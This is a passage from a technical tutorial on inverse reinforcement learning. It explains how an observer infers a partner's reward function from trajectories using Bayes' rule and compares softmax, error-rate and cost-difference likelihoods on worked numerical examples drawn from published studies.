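# Inferring a partner's reward function from observed trajectories: observation models, beliefs and planning

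## From an observed trajectory to a belief about rewards

Reward inference means working out what an agent values from what it does. The agent might be a person whom a robot assists, a taxi driver choosing roads, or a character in a psychologist's animation. Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for the agent, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The problem is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with the reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

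A person's behaviour is usually consistent with several reward functions. Someone who walks to the kitchen and comes back with a cup may want tea, the cup, or a short break from their desk. The most useful output is therefore usually a probability for each candidate reward function. To compute these probabilities, the observer needs an observation model, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate.

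### Terms

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suresh notes in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer typically knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

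A trajectory τ is the partner's sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. It excludes rewards because the observer cannot see them. A reward hypothesis θ is one candidate for the partner's reward function. The return R(τ; θ) is the total reward the trajectory earns if θ is correct, with later rewards discounted if the task requires it.

A small example makes these concrete. A partner can fetch item A, fetch item B, or fetch A and then B. An item the partner wants is worth 3, an unwanted item is worth nothing, and each item fetched costs 1 in effort. There is no discounting. The observer considers three hypotheses, and each gives every route a return:

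| Hypothesis | Fetch A | Fetch B | Fetch A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| wants B | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| wants both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the partner wants only A, for instance, fetching both items earns 3 for A and costs 2 in effort, which leaves 1.

Before seeing anything, the observer assigns each hypothesis a prior probability P(θ). The likelihood P(τ | θ) is the probability that a partner with reward θ would produce trajectory τ, and the observation model supplies it. The posterior P(θ | τ) is the probability of the hypothesis once the observer has seen the trajectory. Bayes' rule connects them:

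P(θ | τ) = P(τ | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(τ | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum at the bottom runs over all the hypotheses, so it is the same number whichever θ stands on the left. Its only job is to make the posterior probabilities add to one, and the rule therefore often appears in a shorter form:

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(τ | θ) P(θ)

The whole set of posterior probabilities is the observer's belief, b(θ).

Two features of the rule often confuse people. First, the likelihoods of all possible trajectories sum to one for a fixed θ, but the likelihoods of a fixed trajectory under the different hypotheses need not, and only their ratios affect the belief. Second, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the partner does. The example has no hypothesis "wants neither", so this observer could never conclude that the partner wants neither, however long it watched.

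### Why transition probabilities cancel

A trajectory depends partly on the partner's choices and partly on chance in the environment. Suresh writes its probability as a product that keeps these apart:

P(τ | θ) = P(s₁) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The middle factor is the partner's policy under θ. The first and last factors describe where the task began and how the world responded to each action, and neither mentions θ. Call their product E(τ). When this expression goes into Bayes' rule, E(τ) multiplies the numerator and also multiplies every term of the sum in the denominator, so it divides out:

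P(θ | τ) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ′) P(θ′)

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) omits both factors from its likelihood for this reason. For example, if the partner slips on a floor that is equally wet whatever they want, the slip carries no information about what they want.

Although the probabilities of the observed transitions cancel, the observer still needs to know how the environment works. The partner presumably chose each action based on where it was likely to lead, so P(aₜ | sₜ, θ) depends on the transition probabilities.

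The cancellation also needs two conditions. The transition probabilities must not vary with θ, and they would if the hypotheses covered, say, how strong or how skilled the partner is as well as what the partner wants. And the observer must see the actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treat a case where the observer sees only the sequence of states. Each step then contributes a sum over the actions that could have caused it:

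Σₐ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a) P(a | sₜ, θ)

The transition probabilities are now weights inside the sum, so they no longer divide out. Suppose a partner at a fork chooses "left" with probability 0.8 if they want A and 0.2 if they want B, and the floor carries them the way they chose nine times in ten and the other way otherwise. An observer who sees the choice "left" has evidence of 4 to 1 for A. If the observer sees only that the partner ended up on the left, the probability of that outcome is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the partner wants A and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if they want B. The evidence for A is then about 2.8 to 1, and it would be 4 to 1 again if the floor were perfectly reliable.

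### The other meaning of "observation model"

In robotics, "observation model" often refers to a model of a sensor. Shahryari and Doshi use the term this way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, where a hidden robot tries to learn a patroller's route so that it can slip past. The robot cannot see the patroller for much of the patrol but can hear movement throughout. Their observation model, Pr(o | s, a), gives the probability of a sensor reading o when the patroller is in state s and takes action a. It describes how the trajectory reaches the observer, whereas the observation model used here, P(τ | θ), describes how the partner's reward gives rise to the trajectory.

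A system with imperfect sensors needs both. If z stands for everything the sensors recorded, then

P(z | θ) = Σ_τ P(z | τ) P(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over all the trajectories that might have produced the recording. The formula assumes that the sensor readings depend on θ only through what the partner did. A tempting shortcut is to pick the single trajectory that best fits the recording and treat it as fact, but Shahryari and Doshi warn against this when the noise is considerable.

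### Origins

Control theorists studied the problem first. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed inverse optimal control in 1964 and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the version that machine learning researchers took up, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Bajgar and colleagues write that the two communities have since stayed somewhat separate and use different methods.

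*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for inferring reward functions in MDPs. Two of its three algorithms assume the agent's entire policy is known, and the third uses a finite set of observed trajectories. All three face what the paper calls degeneracy, which means that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. This set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which they could find efficiently by linear programming. The method returns this one reward function without indicating how many others would have done nearly as well.

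In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a posterior. They illustrate the need for one with a four-state MDP in which high reward at any of three different states would explain the same behaviour. Their model makes two assumptions about the agent. It tries to maximise its total reward, which excludes actions taken merely to explore, and its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. Each of those probabilities is

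P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a; θ))

Here Q\*(s, a; θ) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and α, which later papers mostly write as β, expresses confidence in the agent's ability to pick good actions. Because the formula gives inferior actions some probability, a mistake by the agent is only weak evidence against the true reward. Under a strict assumption of optimality, the same mistake would rule out the true reward.

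The older method is a special case of the Bayesian one. Ramachandran and Amir state that when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. The preference that seemed only to break ties is therefore equivalent to a prior. In their experiments on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies with clearly smaller errors than the original algorithm. The agents were deliberately imperfect, since one had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Both were simulated, however, and a person's mistakes may have quite a different pattern.

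Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the probability from single actions to whole paths. They describe each path by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. They then ask for a distribution over paths whose average counts match the ones in the data. Many distributions satisfy that condition, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond the condition itself. For a deterministic environment the result is

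P(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ)

with Z(θ) as the normaliser, the sum of exp(R) over the available paths. Two paths with the same return get the same probability, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a road network of over 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip that the model had not seen, its most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.79% of the distance. The overlap was 77.30% for a softmax over single actions, like Ramachandran and Amir's, and 72.38% for a rule that predicted the fastest route. These gains are modest, and they are gains in prediction. A model can predict routes well with weights that differ from the drivers' own, and nobody can independently check what a taxi driver values. Ziebart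 and colleagues also look for the weights that make the data most probable, so they end with one estimate rather than the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives. Their formula can still serve as the likelihood in a Bayesian calculation.

Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same mathematics by studying how people understand each other's actions. Baker and colleagues started from the idea that an observer understands an action by running a model of planning backwards, much as vision recovers a scene from an image, which they called inverse planning. Their model uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior over goals with a softmax over actions that has a parameter β. A goal here is a simple reward function that gives a small negative reward for every move until the agent reaches a certain place.

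Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared such models with human judgment. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 such stimuli, the model that best fit the ratings allowed the agent's goal to change occasionally along the way. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated the goal behind the gap as less likely than when the wall was solid. The dot's path was the same in both versions, so they were evidently considering the path it could have taken. The experiment shows that people in a simple setting draw inferences close to the Bayesian ones. It doesn't test whether those inferences are right about real partners, because the dot had no actual goals to compare them with.

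Bajgar and colleagues still use the softmax over Q\* and a prior over rewards. They contribute a faster way to approximate the posterior, which they apply to tasks as large as Atari games played from raw pixels.

### The two-item example at β = 1

Suppose the partner fetches A and stops. The observer starts with a prior of 1/3 on each hypothesis and uses a softmax over the three routes:

P(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ)

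This is the path formula above with the rationality coefficient β added, and the two formulas are the same when β = 1. At β = 0 the partner picks a route at random, and as β grows the partner becomes nearly certain to pick the best route. Transitions in the example are deterministic, so there are no transition factors to cancel.

The likelihood of "fetch A" takes one line for each hypothesis:

- **wants A:** Z = e² + e⁻¹ + e¹ = 7.389 + 0.368 + 2.718 = 10.475, so the likelihood is 7.389 / 10.475 = 0.705.
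- **wants B:** Z = e⁻¹ + e² + e¹ = 10.475 again, so the likelihood is 0.368 / 10.475 = 0.035.
- **wants both:** Z = e² + e² + e⁴ = 7.389 + 7.389 + 54.598 = 69.376, so the likelihood is 7.389 / 69.376 = 0.107.

The equal priors cancel, so the posterior is each likelihood divided by their total, 0.847:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "fetch A" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants A | 0.333 | 0.705 | 0.833 |
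| wants B | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| wants both | 0.333 | 0.107 | 0.126 |

The probability of "wants B" is low because fetching A would have wasted effort under that hypothesis. Fetching A earns 2 under "wants both", the same as under "wants A", but "wants A" is more than six times as probable. The difference comes entirely from Z(θ), because a partner who wanted both items could have taken a route worth 4 and did not. If the partner had also fetched B, the same calculation would have given 0.199 for "wants A", 0.199 for "wants B" and 0.603 for "wants both".

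The prior can still overturn the result. If an observer starts with 0.8 on "wants both" and 0.1 on each of the others, then sees the partner fetch A and stop, the observer ends with 0.535 on "wants both" and 0.443 on "wants A".

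## Choosing the form of the likelihood

The two-item calculation used a softmax over three whole routes, but an observer could use several other rules for P(τ | θ). The rules differ mainly in how improbable they make a partner's mistakes. We compare them on the same observation, in which the partner fetches A and stops. The prior is again 1/3 on each hypothesis, and β = 1 wherever a rule has a β.

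### Strict optimality and error rates

The simplest rule is that the partner always takes a best route:

P(τ | θ) = 1 / N\*(θ) if no route has a higher return than τ under θ, and 0 otherwise

Here N\*(θ) is the number of routes that tie for the highest return. "Fetch A" is the best route only under "wants A", so that hypothesis gets a posterior of 1 and the others get 0.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) obtain strict optimality as the limit of the softmax when β grows without bound. They write it as constraints that keep every θ satisfying R(τ; θ) ≥ R(τ′; θ) for all alternatives τ′. The constraints and the probabilities handle ties differently. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every constraint, so the constraints would not distinguish it from "wants A". The formula with N\* gives the zero reward a likelihood of 1/3, because a partner who cares about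 nothing would pick each of the three routes equally often. The evidence would therefore favour "wants A" by 3 to 1.

Strict optimality is a reasonable assumption when the partner is a program known to find the best plan. It works poorly for people, because one mistake permanently rules out the true hypothesis. If the mistake is suboptimal under every hypothesis, all the likelihoods are zero and the posterior is undefined.

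A common fix assumes that the partner takes a best route with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all N routes. If N\*(θ) is the number of best routes under θ, each best route has probability (1 − ε)/N\*(θ) + ε/N, and any other route has probability ε/N. With ε = 0.1 and three routes, a single best route has probability 0.933 and the others have 0.033 each. The posterior after "fetch A" is 0.933 for "wants A", 0.033 for "wants B" and 0.033 for "wants both".

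The last two numbers ought to differ. A partner who wants both items and stops after A loses 2 units of return, while one who wants only B and fetches A loses 3 and ends up with nothing they wanted. The error-rate rule gives both mistakes the same probability, and would do so even if the larger loss were 300. Its advantage is that the observer does not need to know the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the best route unchanged. The rule fits errors whose probability depends little on the stakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

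Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply an error rate to single actions. Their program watches an object move around a grid and estimates whether it is pursuing one of four goals or just reacting to the cell in front of it. They spread ε over the non-best actions only, which allows them to average over all values of ε exactly and so avoid choosing one. Suppose that under some hypothesis T₊ of the T observed actions were best and T₋ were not. With a uniform prior on ε between 0 and 1, the average is

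∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^T₊ ε^T₋ dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T₊)]

where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to pick T₊ items from T. To get the likelihood, the observer divides this by the number of best actions available at each step where the partner took a best one, and by the number of non-best actions at each of the other steps.

With a uniform prior on the error rate, the observer in the two-item example cannot tell "wants A" from "wants B". On the observed route, the partner makes two decisions with two options each, first fetching A rather than B and then stopping rather than going on to fetch B. Both decisions are best under "wants A", both are mistakes under "wants B", and only the first is best under "wants both". The likelihoods are therefore 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, which give posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. "Wants A" and "wants B" tie because the prior allows error rates close to 1, and a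 partner who wants B but nearly always errs would take the same route.

The problem is milder in Orseau and colleagues' grid, where the object has four possible moves and usually more than one of them is a mistake. Restricting ε to values below 0.5 also helps. In the example, a uniform prior over that range gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

### Softmax over whole trajectories

The softmax over routes, exp(β R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ), makes larger mistakes less probable. It gave "wants both" a posterior probability of 0.126, about three times the 0.041 it gave "wants B", and the remaining hypothesis had 0.833.

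Jeon and colleagues generalise this formula to cover many kinds of human behaviour besides demonstrations. The partner picks an option c from a choice set C, and a grounding function ψ says which trajectory, or which distribution over trajectories, each option leads to:

P(c | θ) = exp(β E[R(τ; θ) | ψ(c)]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[R(τ; θ) | ψ(c′)])

A person who switches a robot off halfway through a task has chosen between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot continuing with the rest of its plan. The button press is therefore evidence that standing still has the higher return. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" corresponds to a random draw from the trajectories that stay off the rug. An observer can multiply the likelihoods of several pieces of evidence if they are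 independent given θ, with a separate β for each kind.

Jeon and colleagues used simulated grid worlds to study which kind of evidence a robot should ask for. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons between two trajectories were more useful later, for fine-tuning. The simulations used the constraint version of the model, in which the person never makes mistakes, so they do not test how well the softmax describes mistakes.

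A softmax over trajectories works best when the observer sees the whole trajectory, can list or sum over the alternatives, and knows that each action has only one possible outcome. Deciding which alternatives to include is a separate problem.

### Softmax over single actions

The observer can also score each action separately, as Ramachandran and Amir did:

P(τ | θ) = ∏ₜ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, aₜ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, a; θ))

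In the example the partner makes two decisions. Q\* for the first includes what the partner can still earn from the second. If a partner who wants only B fetches A first, it loses 1 and can then earn 2 by fetching B, so the value of fetching A first is 1.

| Hypothesis | Q\* of A first | Q\* of B first | P(A first) | Q\* of stopping | Q\* of going on to B | P(stop) | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
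| wants A | 2 | −1 | 0.953 | 0 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| wants B | 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.032 |
| wants both | 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

The posterior is 0.836, 0.038 and 0.126, which is very close to the trajectory version.

Scoring single actions is convenient when the observer has to act before the partner has finished. When the partner has picked up A but has not yet stopped or gone on, the observer can use the first decision alone, which gives a belief of 0.453 for "wants A", 0.128 for "wants B" and 0.419 for "wants both". With a softmax over trajectories, the observer would have to sum over every way the partner might complete the route.

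Scoring an unfinished trajectory only by the rewards earned so far can mislead. Under "wants both", fetching A first and fetching B first each earn 2 after one step, so this method gives them equal probability, even though only a partner who starts with A can reach a total of 4. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) examine this problem for people who compare pairs of short clips. They recommend the bootstrapped return, which is the reward earned so far plus V(s), the person's own estimate of what they can earn from the state where the clip ends.

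The words "own estimate" matter because the partner may be wrong about how the world works. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person prefers a move to the left, believing that a robot leaving the grid on that side will reappear on the right, but the left side is a dead end. An observer who assumes the person knows this and scores actions by their true optimal values will infer that something valuable is on the left. If the observer instead fits V separately from the reward, the person's mistake ends up in V and the inferred reward stays correct. Marklund and Van Roy support this with computational results and a theorem that assumes people judge a clip by how they imagine it would continue. The ordinary softmax over Q\* can lead to the same wrong inference, because the observer usually computes Q\* from the true transition probabilities.

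### When outcomes depend on chance

Trajectory softmax and action softmax can give very different likelihoods when outcomes are random. Suppose a partner can choose between a safe option that gives a reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so the safe option is much better.

A natural way to extend the trajectory softmax to this case is to multiply each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probability of its chance events. At β = 1 the three possible trajectories then have these weights:

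- gamble and win: 0.1 × e¹⁰ = 2,202.6
- gamble and lose: 0.9 × e⁻¹ = 0.3
- take the safe option: e² = 7.4

The two gambling trajectories have nearly all the weight, so the partner gambles with probability 0.997. A softmax on the expected values gives a gambling probability of e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e²) = 0.130.

The weighted-trajectory rule goes wrong because it treats winning as something the partner can choose. It implies that a partner who gambles wins more than 99.9% of the time, although the true chance is 10%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that when outcomes depend on chance, a person cannot choose a specific trajectory in advance and can only choose an action, see what happens and respond.

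This distorts the observer's conclusions about rewards. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether the prize is worth 10 or only 1 to the partner, and everything else is as before. The two rules give the following evidence:

| What the partner does | Weighted trajectories | Softmax on expected values |
|---|---|---|
| takes the safe option | 277 to 1 for "worth 1" | 1.08 to 1 for "worth 1" |
| gambles and wins | 29 to 1 for "worth 10" | 2.3 to 1 for "worth 10" |
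| gambles and loses | 277 to 1 for "worth 1" | 2.3 to 1 for "worth 10" |

Taking the safe option should reveal very little, because it is the better choice whatever the prize is worth. Once the partner has gambled, the result of the draw should reveal nothing more, since the odds of winning are the same under both hypotheses. An observer who weights trajectories gets both wrong. It treats the result of the draw as if the partner had chosen it, so its conclusion reverses depending on whether the partner was lucky.

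Jeon and colleagues' general formula avoids the error when the options are actions or plans, because it takes the expectation before the exponential. The error returns when the options are complete trajectories, which is how they treat demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues therefore model a demonstration as a sequence of action choices and score each action by its soft value. For a general β, soft values satisfy

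Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

and the probability of an action is exp(β Q_soft(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_soft(s, a′)). The partner's own future choices enter through the logarithm of a sum, which leans towards the better options because the partner can choose them. Chance enters through an ordinary average, because the partner has no control over it. The gamble's soft value is thus 0.1, and the probability of gambling is 0.130. The weighted-trajectory rule amounts to replacing the average with (1/β) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(β V(s′)), which values the gamble at 7.70.

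When every transition is certain and there is no discounting, soft values reproduce the trajectory softmax exactly. Each action's probability is exp(β(Q_soft − V_soft)), where Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the V_soft of the next state. In the product over a whole trajectory, every V_soft after the first cancels, leaving exp(β R(τ; θ)) divided by exp(β V_soft(s₁)), which equals Z(θ). In the two-item example, soft values therefore give 0.833, 0.041 and 0.126. These formulas match the trajectory softmax for any β. Ghosal and colleagues define V_soft as the average of Q_soft − log P(a | s), which agrees with these formulas only at β = 1. At other values, the logarithm must be multiplied by 1/β.

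Both Q\* and soft values handle the gamble correctly, so the choice between them depends on what the partner expects of their own later decisions. With Q\*, the partner chooses each action as if they will make no mistakes afterwards, whereas soft values allow for further noisy choices but also add a bonus for having options. Take a partner who wants only A and has just fetched it. The best they can do is stop, so the optimal value is 0. At β = 1 they would sometimes fetch B pointlessly, which lowers their expected reward by 0.27, yet the soft value is 0.31 because the formula adds 0.58 for the randomness of the choice. Soft values therefore favour states with many acceptable continuations, even if the partner has no interest in variety. Q\* is the more natural choice for a partner who plans carefully and occasionally slips, while soft values suit an observer who wants the trajectory softmax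 in a world with chance.

### Cost differences in goal recognition

Computing Q\* or Z(θ) can be impractical when a task has hundreds of actions. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to get a likelihood from ordinary planning software, which takes a goal and searches for a cheap sequence of actions that achieves it. For each possible goal G they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions O in the right order, at cost c(G, O). The other finds the cheapest plan that does not contain them, at cost c(G, ¬O). The likelihood depends on the difference:

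Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ))

This is a softmax over two options, producing the observed behavior or doing something else, each scored by its optimal plan. O can have gaps because the planner fills in whatever the observer missed.

We can apply the rule to the two-item example by defining cost as the negative of the return. Under "wants A", the observed route has a return of 2 and the best alternative has a return of 1, so Δ = −1 and the likelihood is 0.731. The likelihood is 0.047 under "wants B" (Δ = 3) and 0.119 under "wants both" (Δ = 2). This adapts the original model, in which a plan must achieve the goal. In that model, "fetch A and stop" would have probability zero for a partner whose goal is to have both items.

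Comparing c(G, O) with the cost of the best plan overall can miss useful evidence, as an example from Ramírez and Geffner shows. An agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, at a cost of 1 per move, and its first move is up. One goal is directly above it, and the other two are up and to the left and up and to the right. Each goal has a cheapest path that starts with a move up, so this comparison gives the same result for all three. But a path to either side goal could also have started sideways at no extra cost, while starting sideways would have added 2 to the cost of reaching the goal directly above. At β = 1, the first move therefore has probability 0.88 if the goal is directly above and 0.5 if it is to either side.

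The drawback of this method is that it considers only the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost, one of which contains the observed actions. The cost-difference rule gives those actions a probability of 1/2, while a sum over the plans would give 1/4. Ramírez and Geffner describe the method as an approximation that works when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and neither group has a tie for its lowest-cost plan.

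They illustrate the benefit with an agent that wanders across an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so their earlier method, which kept a goal only if some optimal plan matched the observations, would have rejected all six. With cost differences, A, B and C are the most likely goals after three steps, C and D after seven, and E alone, the true goal, after eleven. The belief changes gradually because a detour makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

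Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method's speed and accuracy on six planning domains. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the observer identifies the word from a sample of the agent's actions. With half of the actions visible, an optimal planner always placed the true word among the most likely ones but averaged about 24 minutes per problem. A faster planner with a four-minute limit did equally well. A greedy planner took under a minute and succeeded 54% of the time. In four of the six domains they generated the behaviour from optimal plans, so the tests measure computing time better than they measure how well the method handles real mistakes. The method suits large problems in which the effect of each action is certain and both the partner and the observer know the starting situation.

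The posteriors for the two-item example, side by side, are:

| Form of the likelihood | wants A | wants B | wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate of 0.1 over three routes | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Softmax over trajectories | 0.833 | 0.041 | 0.126 |
| Softmax over actions, Q\* | 0.836 | 0.038 | 0.126 |
| Softmax over actions, soft values | 0.833 | 0.041 | 0.126 |
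| Cost difference | 0.814 | 0.053 | 0.133 |

The four exponential forms differ by about 0.02 at most. Doubling β in the trajectory softmax has a much larger effect, raising "wants A" from 0.833 to 0.978. In a small deterministic problem, an observer can reasonably choose whichever exponential form is easiest to compute.

### Why an exponential?

One justification for the softmax comes from mathematical psychology. R. Duncan Luce's choice rule, from his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, gives each option a positive weight and makes its probability equal to its share of the total weight. The rule rests on the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Under "wants A" at β = 1, for example, the partner is 2.72 times as likely to fetch A alone as to fetch both items, and this ratio would be the same if fetching B alone were impossible. The assumption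 is known to fail when some options are near-duplicates.

Luce's rule does not specify the weights. They must be exponential in the return if the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their returns, because only exponentials turn equal differences into equal ratios. An observer has reason to doubt that condition if they think a loss of 1 matters less to a partner who stands to gain 1,000 than to one who stands to gain 2.

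The other justification, which Jeon and colleagues derive in their appendix, starts from what the observer knows. Suppose it knows that the partner's average return falls short of the best possible return by some amount δ, and knows nothing else about how the partner chooses. As in Ziebart and colleagues' path model, the observer then picks the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the one that maximises

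−Σ_τ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to two conditions:

Σ_τ p(τ) R(τ; θ) = R_max − δ

Σ_τ p(τ) = 1

Attach a multiplier β to the first condition and λ to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + β R(τ; θ) − λ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives a constant times exp(β R(τ; θ)), which is the softmax, and the rationality coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier on the average-return constraint. Unless all routes are equally good, a larger β means a higher average return, so each shortfall δ corresponds to exactly one β. β goes to infinity as δ approaches zero, and it is zero when δ equals the shortfall of a partner who chooses at random. A partner who does worse than random has a negative β and tends to choose the worst options.

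In the two-item example, a partner who wants A and has β = 1 earns 1.635 on average, which is 0.365 less than the best route earns. A partner who wants both items and has the same β falls short by 0.426. An observer who uses one β for every hypothesis therefore assumes that the partner's shortfall depends on the hypothesis. The derivation applies to one reward function at a time, so it does not determine whether β or the shortfall should stay fixed across hypotheses.

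More importantly, the derivation shows what an observer should assume if it knows only the average. It does not show that people behave this way. Jeon and colleagues connect it to Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough, and they conclude that satisficing and softmax choice are equivalent. But the equivalence holds only because they reduce satisficing to its average return. Here are three partners who all want A and all earn 1.635 on average:

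| Partner | Fetch A | Fetch B | Fetch A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax with β = 1 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.259 |
| accepts any route worth at least 1 | 0.635 | 0 | 0.365 |
| sometimes confuses A with B | 0.878 | 0.122 | 0 |

The partner in the second row is a satisficer in Simon's sense and never fetches B alone, while the partner in the third row does so about 12% of the time. An observer who knew which partner it had should use that partner's probabilities instead of the softmax, which would be inaccurate for both. The observer can distinguish the two only with data on the partner's choices. Real people also make systematic errors that no value of β reproduces exactly.

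### Experiments on how people read others

The best-known psychological evidence for softmax observation models comes from three experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009. The experiments used moving dots, which the cover story described as intelligent aliens. In the models, the penalty was 1 for each straight move and √2 for each diagonal move. Baker and colleagues compared four assumptions about an alien's goals: that it has one fixed goal, that its goal can change along the way, that it may visit a subgoal before its final goal, and that its goal is probably whatever it last moved towards, a simple heuristic based only on the latest move.

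The first experiment asked participants about the alien's goal at the moment the animation paused. In the second, another 16 participants saw the full path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched one to four complete trips and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. A participant who had inferred a subgoal would expect the alien to make a detour through it. The cross-validated correlations between the models and the average ratings were:

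| Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model fits very well when it assumes the right kind of goal. In the first experiment, though, the heuristic does almost as well as full inverse planning. The difference comes mostly from a small group of trials with the gap in the wall, in which the alien's latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had earlier ignored the gap, whereas the heuristic's ratings for the two goals were about equal.

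In the first experiment, the best-fitting β was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2.0 for the model in which goals could change, although both were fitted to the same animations and ratings. The fixed-goal model could explain a change of direction only as noise, so it fit best with a lower β, which makes the alien's actions noisier. A low fitted β can therefore mean that the observer has left out a hypothesis rather than that the partner is careless.

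These high correlations are weaker evidence for the softmax itself than they seem. All four models used a softmax with an adjustable β, so the experiments compared ideas about goals but did not test the softmax against an error rate or another noise rule. Baker and colleagues list among their background assumptions that observers expect agents to choose actions probabilistically according to expected value, and they call for direct tests.

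The experiments also cannot show how people choose routes themselves, because the participants only watched. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan nearly optimally in simple navigation, and observers would then be right to assume that they do. They also suggest that people's models of each other may be oversimplified, as their intuitive ideas about physics often are. If so, a robot with the same observation model would agree with human onlookers about what a partner wants, but both could be wrong.

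## Deciding which alternatives the partner could have taken

A return is informative only when compared with what else the partner could have earned. The softmax over trajectories makes this comparison through its normaliser, Z(θ). Because of Z(θ), "fetch A" counted against "wants both" in the two-item example, even though that route earns the same under "wants both" as under "wants A".

Suppose the observer drops Z(θ) and scores each hypothesis by exp(β R) alone. After the partner fetches A and stops, the posterior at β = 1 changes as follows:

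| | wants A | wants B | wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| with Z(θ) | 0.833 | 0.041 | 0.126 |
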